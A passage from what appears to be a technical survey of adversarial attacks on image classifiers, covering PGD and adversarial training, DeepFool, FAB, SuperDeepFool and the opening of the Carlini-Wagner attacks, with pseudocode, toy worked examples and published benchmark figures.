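Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pointed out that the basic iterative method is essentially projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard optimisation algorithm, applied to the negative of the loss. Projection replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. Under an L∞ budget, this is the clipping described above. Under an L2 budget, the attack steps along the normalised gradient and shrinks δ to length ε whenever it grows longer.

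One version of the iterative attack starts at a random point in the ε-box instead of at the original image. The attacker can also restart from new random points, and only one run needs to succeed.

```
repeat for each restart:
    δ ← random point with every entry between −ε and ε
    clip x + δ to [0, 1]
    repeat for each step:
        g ← gradient of J(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to the input
        δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
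        clip every entry of δ to [−ε, ε]
        clip x + δ to [0, 1]
        if C(x + δ) ≠ y: return x + δ
return "no adversarial example found"
```

Adding one bend to the toy classifier shows why small steps can succeed where a large one fails:

f(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 10 · max(0, x₂ − 0.28)

At (0.6, 0.2) the new term is zero, so f is still 1 and the attacker still wants to lower x₁ and raise x₂. With a budget of 0.3, the single sign step lands on (0.3, 0.5), where f = 1.1, so the attack fails. It has overshot the bend at x₂ = 0.28, beyond which raising x₂ increases f. A shorter step in the same direction fails too, because f never drops below 0.44 on that line. Six steps of 0.05, starting from the original input for simplicity, do succeed:

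| Step | x₁ | x₂ | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

At the second step x₂ passes the bend. The new gradient sends it back, while x₁ keeps falling.

### Training against PGD

Mądry and colleagues wanted a strong attack mainly so that they could train against it. They wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

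minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the min-max formulation of adversarial training, the inner maximisation is the fixed-budget attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. If the maximum loss for an image is low enough, no perturbation within the budget can make the classifier mislabel it. Training on FGSM examples has the same form, but FGSM solves only a linearised version of the inner maximisation.

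Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on each batch of training images, then updated the weights using the loss on the perturbed images. Danskin's theorem justifies this update if the loss is smooth and the perturbation δ is the true maximiser, because the gradient at x + δ then gives a direction that lowers the maximum loss. Neither condition holds exactly, since ReLU networks have kinks and PGD finds only local maxima. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on observing that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

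"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" trained networks on adversarial examples made with 40 steps of size 0.01 on MNIST and 7 steps of size 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Training used no restarts, because each image gets a new random start every time it comes up. The network also had to be large enough, since small ones trained this way gave every image the same label.

| Attack | MNIST accuracy, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10 accuracy, ε = 8/255 |
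|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Single sign step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with the training settings | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD they ran | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD on Carlini and Wagner's loss | 94.0% (40 steps) | 46.8% (30 steps) |

With ordinary training, the same CIFAR-10 network was 95.2% accurate on unaltered images and 3.5% accurate under 20-step PGD. Making the network robust lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by about eight percentage points.

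### The argument that PGD stands in for every first-order attacker

A first-order attacker uses gradients but no second derivatives. Mądry and colleagues argued that a network which resists PGD should resist all such attackers. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. From random starting points, PGD raises the loss quickly and then levels off.
2. The local maxima it reaches are far apart, but their losses are nearly equal.
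3. Other attackers who rely on gradients will therefore not find much higher losses.
4. Nearly all optimisation in machine learning relies on gradients, so a network that resists PGD will resist a wide range of attacks, including all current ones.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" plots the loss over 20 runs of projected gradient descent (PGD) per image and shows that it stops rising after a small number of steps. The paper also reports running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five example images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers, for both ordinary and PGD-trained networks. The maxima were about as far from each other as random points in the box of allowed perturbations.

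Mądry and colleagues call the third step a conjecture. They accept that isolated maxima with much higher losses may exist, and claim only that gradient methods would struggle to find them. They compare this to the assumption in cryptography that an attacker has limited computing power. As further evidence, they cite their networks' resistance to other attacks, including PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss and adversarial examples transferred from other networks.

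Five images is a small sample. The argument also depends on two unlisted assumptions: that the PGD runs were well tuned, and that an attack which cannot raise the loss further cannot find more errors.

### Step size and number of steps

A step that is too large can stop PGD from ever reaching an error. On the bent toy classifier, steps of 0.15 bring x₁ to its limit of 0.3 and then leave x₂ jumping between 0.2 and 0.35, so f alternates between 0.1 and 0.2 and never becomes negative. *WITCHcraft* (2019) tries to prevent such cycling by drawing a new random step size for every pixel at every step.

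Steps can also be too small. Forty steps of 0.01 move a pixel by at most 0.4, but the box at ε = 0.3 is 0.6 wide, so a pixel that starts near one edge cannot reach the other. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tried these settings on an MNIST network trained with logit squeezing, a defence that penalises large logits. The network kept 70.6% accuracy, but only 39.0% when the attack used 200 steps of about 0.2. The same change lowered a PGD-trained network's accuracy only from 95.2% to 92.7%, so the effect of bad settings depends heavily on the model.

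Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) report in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* that the popular sign steps with a fixed size of about ε/10 were suboptimal on every dataset and model they had tested over a year. Their usual starting point is Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each pixel, with the step size cut tenfold halfway through the attack and again at three quarters, but they recommend tuning these values for each model.

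The number of steps made an even larger difference to a defence called adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network to give similar logits to an image and its adversarial version. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) reported that the defence raised accuracy on ImageNet under PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) found that increasing the steps from 20 to 100 considerably lowered the released model's accuracy, and that using up to 1,000 steps lowered it to 0.6%. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result, but replied that their own figures came from different models, which they had not released. For the released model, at least, the defence mostly meant that PGD needed more steps to reach the same errors, because the loss surface was bumpier.

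Neither case refutes Mądry and colleagues' conjecture, since both stronger attacks were still PGD. But both show that saying a model "resists PGD" means little if the attack's settings are unknown.

### Local maxima and restarts

Losses do not cluster this way for every network. Mosbach and colleagues ran PGD from 10,000 random starting points on an MNIST network trained with clean logit pairing, which pushes the logits of different unaltered images towards each other. For some images the final losses spread widely, and only a few starting points led to a loss high enough to guarantee an error. Using all 10,000 restarts cut this network's accuracy from 29.1% to 4.1%, and the logit-squeezing network's from 39.0% to 5.0%. The PGD-trained network's accuracy fell less, from 92.7% to 88.0%.

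Even a linear classifier can have a local maximum that traps the attack. Gowal and colleagues describe a case with one input and three classes. Moving right brings one wrong class's score closer to the correct class's score, but not above it within the budget. Moving left lets the other wrong class overtake the correct one. If PGD starts on the right, it moves to the right-hand edge and fails. A random start has a 50% chance of success, so at least one of two random starts succeeds 75% of the time.

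Restarts also add less variety than one might expect from their number. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, found an average distance of only 0.38 between the logits of different random starting points on a robust CIFAR-10 model. They then used the first two steps of each run to move the image's logits in a random direction, which raised the distance to 6.41. With the same total number of steps, this lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from 46.06% to 44.45%. The result weakens the evidence from clustering, because if the network produces similar logits for 100,000 random starts, similar final losses are less surprising and reveal less about the rest of the box.

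Restarts are still common. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reran PGD from three random starts per input on vision transformers and on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. With the restarts, the attacks succeeded more often, but the comparison between the models did not change.

For small networks, an exact solver can count the errors that PGD misses. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) encodes each ReLU that could be either on or off as a binary variable and uses a solver to search every combination. On a PGD-trained MNIST network with 400 hidden units, at ε = 0.1, PGD found errors on 9.03% of the test images, and the true figure was 9.74%. The gap was much larger on a network trained with a different method, where at ε = 0.4 PGD found errors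 on 39.22% of the images and the solver found them on 48.98%. PGD was most likely to miss an error when the nearest one lay close to the edge of the budget.

PGD seems even less reliable under L2 budgets. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) compared several attacks on three MNIST models at five L2 budgets. The stronger of its two PGD settings overstated robust accuracy by 10.11% on average and by 50.4% in the worst case, relative to the lowest accuracy any of the attacks achieved.

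Mądry and colleagues tested their MNIST network with L2 perturbations and reported good accuracy even at a length of 4.5. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018), which used a wider range of attacks, describes the same network as highly susceptible to both L2 and L0 perturbations. The network's first layer may explain the disagreement. Mądry and colleagues had found that it uses only three of its 32 filters, each of which outputs zero for any pixel below a threshold. The gradient is also zero below that threshold, so it does not show a gradient attack that a large change to a few dark pixels would help.

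### The choice of loss

PGD can maximize any loss, but the usual choice is cross-entropy. The main alternative is a margin loss, the largest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class, which is positive exactly when the image is misclassified. Gowal and colleagues found that the two losses perform about equally on most models, though the margin loss is sometimes slightly better.

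Their own attack, MultiTargeted, runs PGD separately for each wrong class and maximises that class's logit minus the correct class's logit. It always succeeds in the three-class example above, because one of its runs targets the wrong class that can be reached within the budget. They prove that it finds an optimal attack whenever the network is linear within the budget.

On the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues' public challenge, Gowal and colleagues' best ordinary PGD attack left 44.51% accuracy after 1,000 steps and 180 restarts. MultiTargeted left 44.05% with the same amount of computation. Extra restarts of ordinary PGD had stopped helping by then, so an attack can stop finding new errors while others remain within the budget. On the MNIST network, PGD was the stronger attack, leaving 88.21% accuracy compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues attribute this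 to that network being far from linear, which makes the number of restarts more important than the loss.

*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that no loss was reliable on every model. The margin loss was best on average but sometimes did worse than cross-entropy. Switching from one to the other within a single run lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.05 percentage points on average.

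These gains are modest for the networks Mądry and colleagues trained. The lowest accuracies Tashiro and colleagues reached on the challenge networks, after tuning, were 88.13% on MNIST and 44.00% on CIFAR-10, both within two points of the 2017 results for the same kind of network. The conjecture held fairly well for PGD-trained networks under the L∞ budget used in their training, but poorly for several other defences.

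### High-loss images that do not fool the model

In *SDM*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the attack with the higher loss fails. They made two altered copies of one image, both with a budget of 8/255. The correct label is class 4 of 10.

| | Probability of class 4 (correct) | Probability of class 6 | Cross-entropy loss | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | 30.25% | 20.24% | 1.196 | 4, so the attack fails |
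| Second copy | 34.74% | 57.45% | 1.057 | 6, so the attack succeeds |

The cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, but the predicted label also depends on whether any other class has a higher probability. In the first copy, the correct class has 30% and the other 70% is spread over nine classes, none of which reaches 30%, so the image is still classified correctly. In the second copy, most of the remaining probability is on class 6. An attack that only maximizes the loss selects the first copy. Both losses lie between ln 2 and ln 10, where the loss alone does not determine whether the classification is correct.

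This exposes a gap in the argument for PGD as a universal first-order attacker. Even if no gradient method could find a higher loss than PGD, another might still find a misclassified input with a lower loss.

To see how common such cases are, Liu and colleagues looked for CIFAR-10 images on which PGD failed but another attack succeeded. On a PGD-trained ResNet-18, they found 190 such images using Carlini and Wagner's attack. The loss on PGD's versions of these images was on average 0.105 higher than on Carlini and Wagner's. Across their tests, they put the rate of such cases at 1.5% to 3%. The rate of high-loss failures may be somewhat lower, since a higher average doesn't mean PGD's loss was higher on every image.

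Their attack, Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), aims to maximise the gap in probability between the most probable wrong class and the correct one. Liu and colleagues argue that maximising this gap directly tends to get stuck, so SDM works in stages, each starting from the previous stage's result. The first stage lowers the probability of the correct class. Later stages use a ratio that rewards a wider gap and pushes down the second most probable class, then the third, and so on, which concentrates the probability on one wrong class. The attack then repeats the cycle. A 500-step run has four cycles of five stages, with 25 steps in each stage. SDM failed on 20 of the 190 images above.

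The next table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-34 with a budget of 8/255. Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. MART is a later form of adversarial training.

| Attack | PGD-trained network | MART | Average over four defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 56.55% | 48.47% | 49.26% |
| Auto-PGD | 57.28% | 49.37% | 50.07% |
| Carlini and Wagner's loss, same budget | 56.28% | 53.70% | 52.47% |
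| SDM | 58.79% | 54.43% | 54.30% |

SDM beats PGD by about five points on average, but Carlini and Wagner's older objective, which also compares classes, accounts for more than three of those points. On the PGD-trained network, SDM beats PGD by only 2.2 points.

In Liu and colleagues' results for the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, Auto-PGD is slightly ahead of SDM from 16/255 upwards (92.93% to 92.63% at 16/255), although they state that SDM is the strongest of these attacks at every budget they tried. SDM also roughly matches AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, with much less computation. On one large ImageNet model, SDM succeeded on 70.31% of images in 3.12 GPU-hours, while AutoAttack succeeded on 70.52% in 111.92. Liu and colleagues chose the numbers of cycles, stages and steps by trial and error, and warn that a new architecture or dataset may need different ones.

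## DeepFool and the distance to the decision boundary

Unlike PGD, DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced in 2015, is a minimum-norm attack and needs no budget. It estimates the classifier's pointwise robustness at the image x:

Δ(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖₂ for which C(x + δ) ≠ C(x)

To compare classifiers, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide Δ(x) by the image's L2 norm, ‖x‖₂, and average this ratio over the test set. A result of 0.01 means that the norm of the smallest perturbation is, on average, 1% of the image's norm.

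This definition uses the model's predicted label, not the correct one. If the model already mislabels an image, an attacker doesn't need to change it, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that moving the image to the nearest boundary might even correct the mistake. An evaluator who cares about accuracy should therefore count the distance for mislabeled images as zero.

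### The linear case

For a linear classifier f(x) = w·x + b, whose label is the sign of f, the distance has an exact formula. To reach the boundary, δ must satisfy w·δ = −f(x). As with FGSM's L2 step, the most efficient direction is parallel to the gradient, which here is w, so the smallest perturbation is

δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

This moves x to its orthogonal projection on the boundary, a distance of |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂. On the toy classifier, f = 1 and w = (3, −4), so δ = −(3, −4)/25 = (−0.12, 0.16). Its length is 0.2, the same minimum that the L-BFGS search took repeated optimisations to reach.

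With more than two classes, the current class has a separate boundary with each other class, where their logits are equal. The attacker computes the distance to each boundary and projects onto the nearest, which may not belong to the class with the second-highest logit. Suppose the current class A has a logit 1 higher than class B's and 2 higher than class C's, and the gradients of those two differences have lengths 2 and 10. The boundary with B is 0.5 away, but the boundary with C is 0.2 away.

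### The algorithm for networks

A network's decision boundaries are curved, so DeepFool replaces each difference between logits with its linear approximation at the current point. It then projects the point onto the nearest of the resulting flat boundaries and repeats the process from there.

```
c ← C(x)
δ ← 0
while C(x + δ) = c:
    for each class k other than c:
        f_k ← Z_k(x + δ) − Z_c(x + δ)
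        w_k ← gradient of f_k at x + δ
    l ← the class k with the smallest |f_k| / ‖w_k‖₂
    δ ← δ + |f_l| · w_l / ‖w_l‖₂²
return 1.02 · δ
```

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fewer than three iterations were usually enough. They added the factor of 1.02 because the iterates often converge to the boundary without crossing it.

The reason is easiest to see with one input, where the two-class version of DeepFool is Newton's method for finding a root. Take f(x) = x² − 0.25, which has a boundary at x = 0.5, and start at x = 1. Each step replaces x with x − f(x)/f′(x), which gives 0.625, then 0.5125, then 0.50015. The curve lies above its tangents, so as x decreases, each tangent reaches zero before the curve does, and x never gets past 0.5. Multiplying the total change, −0.49985, by 1.02 moves x to 0.490, where f is about −0.01 and the label has changed.

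In exact arithmetic, the loop above would never end on this function. To make it stop, an implementation can test the scaled point after every step or limit the number of iterations, as the version that Papernot and colleagues document does.

An image has thousands of pixel values, so f = 0 holds on a surface and many steps would satisfy the linearised equation. DeepFool takes the shortest of them. Numerical analysts call this the normal flow method, and its convergence theory guarantees, under suitable conditions, that the iterates converge to a point on the surface, though not necessarily the nearest one.

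Other norms need only a different formula for the distance to a flat boundary. Under L∞, that distance is |f| / ‖w‖₁, and the step changes every value by the same amount:

δ = −f(x) · sign(w) / ‖w‖₁

On the toy classifier, this step is (−1/7, 1/7). FGSM takes the same step if the attacker chooses ε = 1/7, whereas DeepFool computes the step size.

### The original comparison

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with FGSM and L-BFGS on six networks. The table gives the average size of the perturbation relative to the norm of the image, with the time per image in brackets.

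| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 (50 ms) | 0.39 (10 ms) | 0.12 (over 2 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.13 (50 ms) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 (510 ms) | 0.035 (50 ms) | – |
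| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | – |

DeepFool found slightly smaller perturbations than L-BFGS and was at least 30 times faster. It also gave the first measurements of this kind for leading classifiers on ImageNet. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wrote that a perturbation 1,000 times smaller than the image was enough to fool these classifiers, although the averages they reported were about 1/530 of the image's size for GoogLeNet and 1/370 for CaffeNet.

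The comparison with FGSM is less fair because FGSM is an L∞ attack and the table measures perturbations in L2, where changing every pixel by the full ε adds up to a large perturbation. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues repeated the comparison in L∞ on the four smaller networks, FGSM's perturbations were 1.9 to 3 times as large as DeepFool's, down from 3.5 to 5.2 times in L2.

The DeepFool paper also gave FGSM a single ε for each network, the smallest that fooled 90% of the images. Easily fooled images therefore received the same large change as difficult ones, while DeepFool fitted its perturbation to each image. Searching for the best ε per image would have taken little computation and narrowed the gap between the two methods further. On a linear classifier with two classes, it would have removed the L∞ gap.

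### Fine-tuning on adversarial examples

In the same paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested whether the choice of attack matters for training. They trained the four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more epochs at half the learning rate, using only adversarial examples from one attack, and then measured robustness with DeepFool.

Training on DeepFool's examples raised the average distance by about 50% on the MNIST networks and about 40% on the Network in Network model. Training on FGSM's examples sometimes lowered it. Error on unaltered test images followed the same pattern:

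| Network | Original images | DeepFool examples | FGSM examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.0% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that FGSM's perturbations were too large. To check, they multiplied DeepFool's perturbations by 2 and 3 before training on them, and the resulting networks were less robust. Some of the enlarged perturbations turned a 1 into what looked like a real 7, so the training label was wrong. The earlier table supports this explanation, since on LeNet the average FGSM perturbation had the same norm as the image.

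The experiment is therefore better evidence about the size of the perturbations than about the merits of the two attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues had improved accuracy by training on FGSM examples with a fixed ε, but they mixed in the original images. The gains of 40% and 50% also come from testing networks with the same attack used to train them, so the gains might be smaller under a stronger attack.

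In a last experiment, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned the Network in Network model on FGSM examples at a tenth of the original learning rate, and measured its robustness after each epoch with both FGSM and DeepFool. Robustness rose much more when measured with FGSM, and the FGSM measurements did not show the drop that appeared with DeepFool after the first epoch. They concluded that an imprecise attack can mislead researchers about whether training has helped. Later work applied the same criticism to DeepFool.

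### Why DeepFool's distances are too long

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm is greedy and may not find the smallest perturbation. Each step takes the shortest route to the linearised boundary from the current point, which is no longer the original image after the first step.

For example, if f(x) = x₁x₂ − 0.1 and the starting point is (0.8, 0.4), three DeepFool steps lead to (0.681, 0.147), which is essentially on the boundary and 0.280 from the start. The nearest boundary point, (0.753, 0.133), is 0.271 from the start.

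DeepFool can also overshoot. If it starts at x = 0.1 instead of 1 on f(x) = x² − 0.25, the slope is only 0.2, so the first step has length 1.2, although the boundary is 0.4 away. This step changes the label, so the loop stops without correcting the overshoot.

In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) looked for both errors on CIFAR-10 networks. If a perturbation ends exactly on the boundary, shrinking it even slightly should restore the original label. On a ResNet-18, most of DeepFool's perturbations kept fooling the network until the researchers had shrunk them by about 10%.

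The smallest perturbation should also meet the boundary at a right angle, unless the limits on pixel values prevent this. At a right angle, the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the boundary's normal is 1. The average cosine for DeepFool's perturbations was 0.89 on a small LeNet, but only 0.14 on the ResNet-18 and 0.21 on a wide residual network.

The linear estimate is more reliable close to the boundary, because the gradient can change less over a shorter distance. *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini et al., 2022) uses this to bound the error in an estimated distance. For images near enough to the boundary, its two methods have a provable guarantee that DeepFool lacks.

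DeepFool has two more practical limits. It is untargeted, because it always moves toward the nearest boundary, and it needs a gradient for every class it considers. Computing gradients for all 1,000 ImageNet classes is slow, so the implementation that Papernot and colleagues describe lets the user choose how many classes to test.

### The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, kept DeepFool's linearisation and its choice of the nearest boundary, but added a pull towards the original image. Each iteration of their attack, known as FAB, works as follows:

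1. Project both the current point and the original image onto the linearised boundary.
2. Move to a weighted average of the two projections, overshooting slightly. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the original image's projection gets a weight of at most 0.1, and the overshoot is 5%.
3. If the new point has a wrong label, save it if it is the closest so far, then move a tenth of the way back to the original image and continue.

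DeepFool stops once the image is misclassified, but FAB continues from there to look for a misclassified image closer to the original. After the last iteration, FAB briefly searches along the line to the original image to shorten the perturbation further if possible. It can also restart from random points whose distance from the original is half the smallest adversarial distance found so far.

FAB's projection accounts for the limits on pixel values, whereas DeepFool implementations project first and clip afterwards. On the toy classifier, the point (0.95, 0.9) has f = −0.75, and plain projection moves it to (1.04, 0.78). Clipping then gives (1, 0.78), where f is still −0.12. FAB's projection moves the point directly to (1, 0.75), which is on the boundary.

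The next table gives the average robust accuracy under each attack, over several models and five budgets, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. PGD and FAB used 100 restarts on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 10 on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts ImageNet photographs into a few broad classes.

| Datasets and norm | DeepFool | PGD | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and CIFAR-10, L∞ | 58.81% | 46.07% | 45.47% |
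| MNIST and CIFAR-10, L2 | 56.10% | 44.94% | 35.57% |
| Restricted ImageNet, L∞ | 35.61% | 26.91% | 27.83% |
| Restricted ImageNet, L2 | 45.69% | 31.75% | 33.24% |

FAB beat DeepFool everywhere, but on Restricted ImageNet it was slightly weaker than PGD. In DeepFool's worst result, for one model and L2 budget, it left accuracy 91.4 percentage points higher than the best attack did. In a separate test on an adversarially trained MNIST network, Croce and Hein added their changes to DeepFool one at a time, and each made the attack stronger.

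Multiplying all the logits by a constant also does not change FAB's result, because it scales the numerator and denominator of the distance |f_k| / ‖w_k‖ equally. DeepFool's steps share this property, but the cross-entropy gradient that PGD normally uses does not. When the logits are very large, the correct class's softmax probability rounds to 1 in floating-point arithmetic, and the gradient becomes zero.

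Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network whose designers had reported 31.4% robust accuracy at 8/255. PGD on the cross-entropy loss left it with 90.2% accuracy. Dividing the logits by a million, which does not change the predicted labels, let PGD reduce this to 12.9%, or 2.5% with a larger step size. FAB reduced it to 0.3% without rescaling.

For datasets with many classes, Croce and Hein proposed a version of FAB that aims at one likely wrong class per run, so it needs the gradient of only one difference between logits. Any wrong label still counts as a success. AutoAttack includes FAB.

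### SuperDeepFool

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues made a smaller change. SuperDeepFool runs DeepFool until it finds a wrong label, computes the gradient w of the relevant difference between logits there, and keeps only the part of the perturbation that is parallel to w:

δ ← (δ·w / ‖w‖₂²) · w

This correction turns the perturbation towards the boundary's normal and can only shorten it. If the shortened perturbation no longer changes the label, the attack runs DeepFool again from the resulting image and repeats the correction.

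In the example with f(x) = x₁x₂ − 0.1, DeepFool stopped at a distance of 0.280. One correction moves the point to (0.743, 0.134), where f is just below zero and the label has changed. The distance is now 0.2725, within 0.5% of the true minimum.

The researchers also tried applying the correction more often. On one CIFAR-10 network, plain DeepFool had a median distance of 0.15. Alternating one DeepFool step with one correction gave 0.13, and following each step with three corrections gave 0.14. Running DeepFool all the way to a wrong label before each correction gave 0.10. They tentatively suggest that repeated corrections undo progress towards the boundary.

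The next table gives the median L2 distance, with the average number of gradient computations per image in brackets.

| Model | DeepFool | FAB | SuperDeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.26 (14) | 0.11 (100) | 0.09 (25) |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 0.31 (23) | 0.10 (900) | 0.09 (37) |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 1.36 (34) | 0.81 (900) | 0.80 (49) |
| MNIST, certified training | 5.31 (43) | 3.34 (10,000) | 1.37 (52) |

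On the two ImageNet models, SuperDeepFool improved only slightly on FAB, and its main advantage was speed. On the MNIST model, ALMA, a slower minimum-norm attack, was stronger than SuperDeepFool, with a median perturbation size of 1.26 after 1,000 gradients. SuperDeepFool's perturbations were not quite perpendicular to the boundary, with an average cosine of 0.72 to the boundary's normal on the ResNet-18.

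Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues added a line search that shortens DeepFool's finished perturbation until it only just changes the label. This removes overshoot but leaves the direction unchanged, so it helps to separate DeepFool's two errors.

| CIFAR-10 model | DeepFool | DeepFool with line search | SuperDeepFool with line search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Adversarially trained, first | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
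| Adversarially trained, second | 1.73 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| Adversarially trained, third | 1.36 | 1.13 | 1.04 |

The line search shortened DeepFool's perturbations by 15% to 19%. On the ordinary model, most of the gap between DeepFool and SuperDeepFool remained, so the main problem there was the direction of DeepFool's perturbations. On the third adversarially trained model, overshoot accounted for most of the gap.

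SuperDeepFool also requires little enough computation to be used for adversarial training. A CIFAR-10 network trained on its examples had a median distance to the decision boundary of 1.01, as measured with SuperDeepFool, compared with 0.73 for a network trained on examples from DDN, another minimum-norm attack. Under AutoAttack with an L2 budget of 0.5, however, the two networks had almost the same robust accuracy, at 68.1% and 67.5%.

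### DeepFool as a measuring tool

DeepFool is fast enough to track distances to the boundary where a stronger attack would take too long. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, used it after every epoch of training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing. When DeepFool failed on an image, they added random noise and tried again.

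The average distance to the decision boundary jumped after the first epoch and then declined. It declined much less under adversarial training. Mickisch and colleagues could not fully explain the decline, but they doubted that overfitting was the cause, because the distance fell while test accuracy was still improving. Misclassified images were closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones.

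These distances are upper bounds, so comparing them is safe only if DeepFool overestimates by a similar factor each time. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found a case where it did not. They trained a ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. Pooling raised the median distance from 0.40 to 0.90 when measured with DeepFool, but from 0.16 to 0.21 when measured with SuperDeepFool. Pooling did seem to help, but the increase was about 30% with SuperDeepFool, compared with 125% with DeepFool. The trend that Mickisch and colleagues found may be real, but its size is uncertain unless it is measured with a stronger attack.

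DeepFool also ranked low for accuracy in a larger comparison. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) ran more than 100 implementations of 20 attacks with the same limit on computation. It scored each against the smallest distance any of them found for each image, so 100% means matching the best result on every image. On CIFAR-10, the DeepFool implementation in the Foolbox library scored 40.6% under L2 and 46.8% under L∞, among the five worst results in both norms. The top scores were 92.9% and 97.6%. DeepFool was faster, taking 21 seconds under L2 compared with 278 for DDN, the top-ranked attack.

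*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) assembles a pool of seven minimum-norm attacks for evaluating defences, which includes neither DeepFool nor FAB. But one of the seven, a minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD, begins with a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, much like DeepFool's first step, and then adjusts that estimate as the attack proceeds.

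## The Carlini-Wagner attacks

In 2016 Carlini and Wagner published three targeted minimum-norm attacks, one each for the L2, L0 and L∞ norms. Like the earlier L-BFGS attack, they minimise the distance plus a penalty, but they use a different penalty, optimiser and method of keeping pixel values valid. DeepFool instead projects the image onto an estimated boundary.

### The L2 attack

Szegedy and colleagues had replaced the condition C(x + δ) = t with the cross-entropy loss for t. Carlini and Wagner replace it with an objective h that is zero or less exactly when the network gives the target label. (They call it f, but that letter already stands for the toy classifier's score.) Their preferred objective is a margin loss:

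h(x′) = max(Z_other(x′) − Z_t(x′), 0)

Here x′ is the altered image and Z_other is the largest logit of any class except t. The attack then solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·h(x + δ) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The L-BFGS attack multiplied the distance by the constant c. The Carlini-Wagner attacks multiply the penalty by c instead, so a larger c gives more weight to reaching the target label rather than less.

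If the target on the toy classifier is the negative class, whose logit is fixed at 0, then h equals f where f is positive and 0 elsewhere. Until the point reaches the boundary, the best perturbation is δ = −(c/2)·(3, −4), which lowers f by 12.5c. With c = 0.04, δ is (−0.06, 0.08) and the attack stops halfway, at f = 0.5. With c = 0.08, δ is (−0.12, 0.16) and the point reaches the boundary at the minimum distance of 0.2.

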